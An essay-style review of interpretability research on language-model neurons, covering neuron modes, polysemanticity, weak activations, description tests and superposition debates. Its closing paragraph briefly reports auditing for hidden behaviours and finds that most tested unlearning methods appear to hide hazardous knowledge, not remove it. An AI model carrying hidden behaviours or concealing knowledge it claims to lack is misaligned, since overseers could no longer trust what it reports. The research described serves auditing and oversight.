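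A list of 286,000 neurons is useless for explaining one word, even if each neuron is perfectly labelled. Particular behaviours may need far fewer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues had already shown that circuits built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from autoencoder features, and used this to trace circuits through a model's own neurons. In November, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) described groups of neurons that are both necessary for a prediction and nearly sufficient. In one case, the researchers kept six neurons, plus four that are always active, and removed all other MLP neurons in the same six layers. The predictions changed by a median KL divergence of 0.053, which is about the difference between a 50–50 choice and a 34–66 one. The method found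 no such group for many prompts, either because it missed one or because the computation isn't sparse.

### The Colorado neuron and its tornadoes

Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive each of a neuron's activations and which later neurons use its output. They then group activations with similar connections into modes. Most neurons have only one mode, or one that accounts for the vast majority of the neuron's effects. Others have several, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes.

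An invented version shows how a model could use such a neuron. Suppose that it has an activation of 3 in a text about Denver and also in one about a storm. It adds exactly the same pattern to the residual stream each time, because a neuron has only one pattern. Any difference has to come from elsewhere. If other neurons detect the storm at strength 2, a later tornado neuron could compute

max(0, Colorado + storm − 4)

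This gives 1 in the storm text and 0 in the Denver text. The Colorado neuron is ambiguous by itself, but its meaning is clear from the context.

Olah's team also thought polysemantic neurons worked this way in 2020, when they said that later layers could tell a car from a dog. Modes therefore describe polysemanticity more than they remove it. Tigges and colleagues don't claim to remove it, and write that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic". They change what they count, asking how many things a neuron does in the network's computation and treating the similarity of the texts as secondary.

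The new description is still useful if the list of modes is short, because someone can then try to interpret the weight between two neurons. But a short list can be incomplete. If a mode accounts for one in 1,000 of a neuron's strong activations, a random sample of 100 will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. Rare modes also have little effect on average, but they would matter most to anyone looking for unusual behaviour.

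Shone and Dunlap, who worked in a programme for outside researchers at Anthropic, study the same problem by looking at neurons' outputs. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. This is supporting evidence from outside Goodfire, but the test only counts unrelated concepts added at the same time. The "John" neuron passes because it adds only "John", even though it does so for things as unrelated as a password-cracking tool and a Gospel.

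### Can anyone ignore the weak activations?

Much of the case depends on strong activations. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of poles with one job depends on how many weak activations one counts. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him, and one for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata thinks weak activations mostly add related things. When a tool reported unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron, the next word was often "boat", but the tool used only the text before the neuron responded.

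These are reasonable examples, and autoencoder features have the same problem, since the Golden Gate Bridge feature's weak activations have little to do with the bridge. But a small rise in average loss doesn't show that the weak activations are unimportant. In the image network that recognised places, removing the bed unit barely changed overall accuracy but badly reduced accuracy on youth hostels and bedrooms. A model could likewise keep predicting ordinary text well while losing something rarer. Tigges and colleagues found that some usually small activations, the double negatives in the last row of the table above, helped restore the model's reasoning.

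They also tested whether short descriptions of neurons predict what the neurons do. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote the description. Given only that description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is an easy test, because random text rarely exposes a description that is too broad. The 2023 scores had the same weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* gives another reason not to rely on such scores alone.

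The other two tests are harder to pass. In one, the researchers turned a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that a perfect simulation could have repaired. For example, if turning the neuron off raised the loss by 0.10 and a perfect simulation could undo 0.08 of that, the simulation from the description would undo about 0.058. In the other test, a model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A wrong description would be unlikely to lead to such text. Both tests concern strong activations, so they can't show what the weak ones do.

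testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the results come from. People want interpretability partly to predict what a model will do in situations nobody has seen, and a description that works on ordinary text may fail there. The post suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a simple standard: the explanation should say more about what the model will do than the prompt does.

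### Clean neurons, tangled connections

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons but expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where compression is much more necessary. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has more than 450,000 MLP neurons, and all of them write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that the drawbacks of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefits.

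If so, naming every neuron would not make the weights readable, because the interference that researchers encountered when they tried to read Claude's weights would remain. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), at Anthropic, examined this interference in a one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They also hold that each neuron contributes to several features depending on the context, a view Cammarata rejects. Linsefors's position shows that one can give up this view and still expect the interference.

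Reactions to Cammarata's essay were divided. 高 quotes an OpenAI researcher who called it an important moment in the history of science. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, collects the objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety theory, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

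Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent measure different things. A person could know what every neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of them together produce an answer, just as someone could list ear and snout detectors without knowing how a dog-head circuit works. Cammarata concedes that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

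Neurons do have one practical advantage over trained features: they come with the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training anything. The neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, appear to hide it instead.
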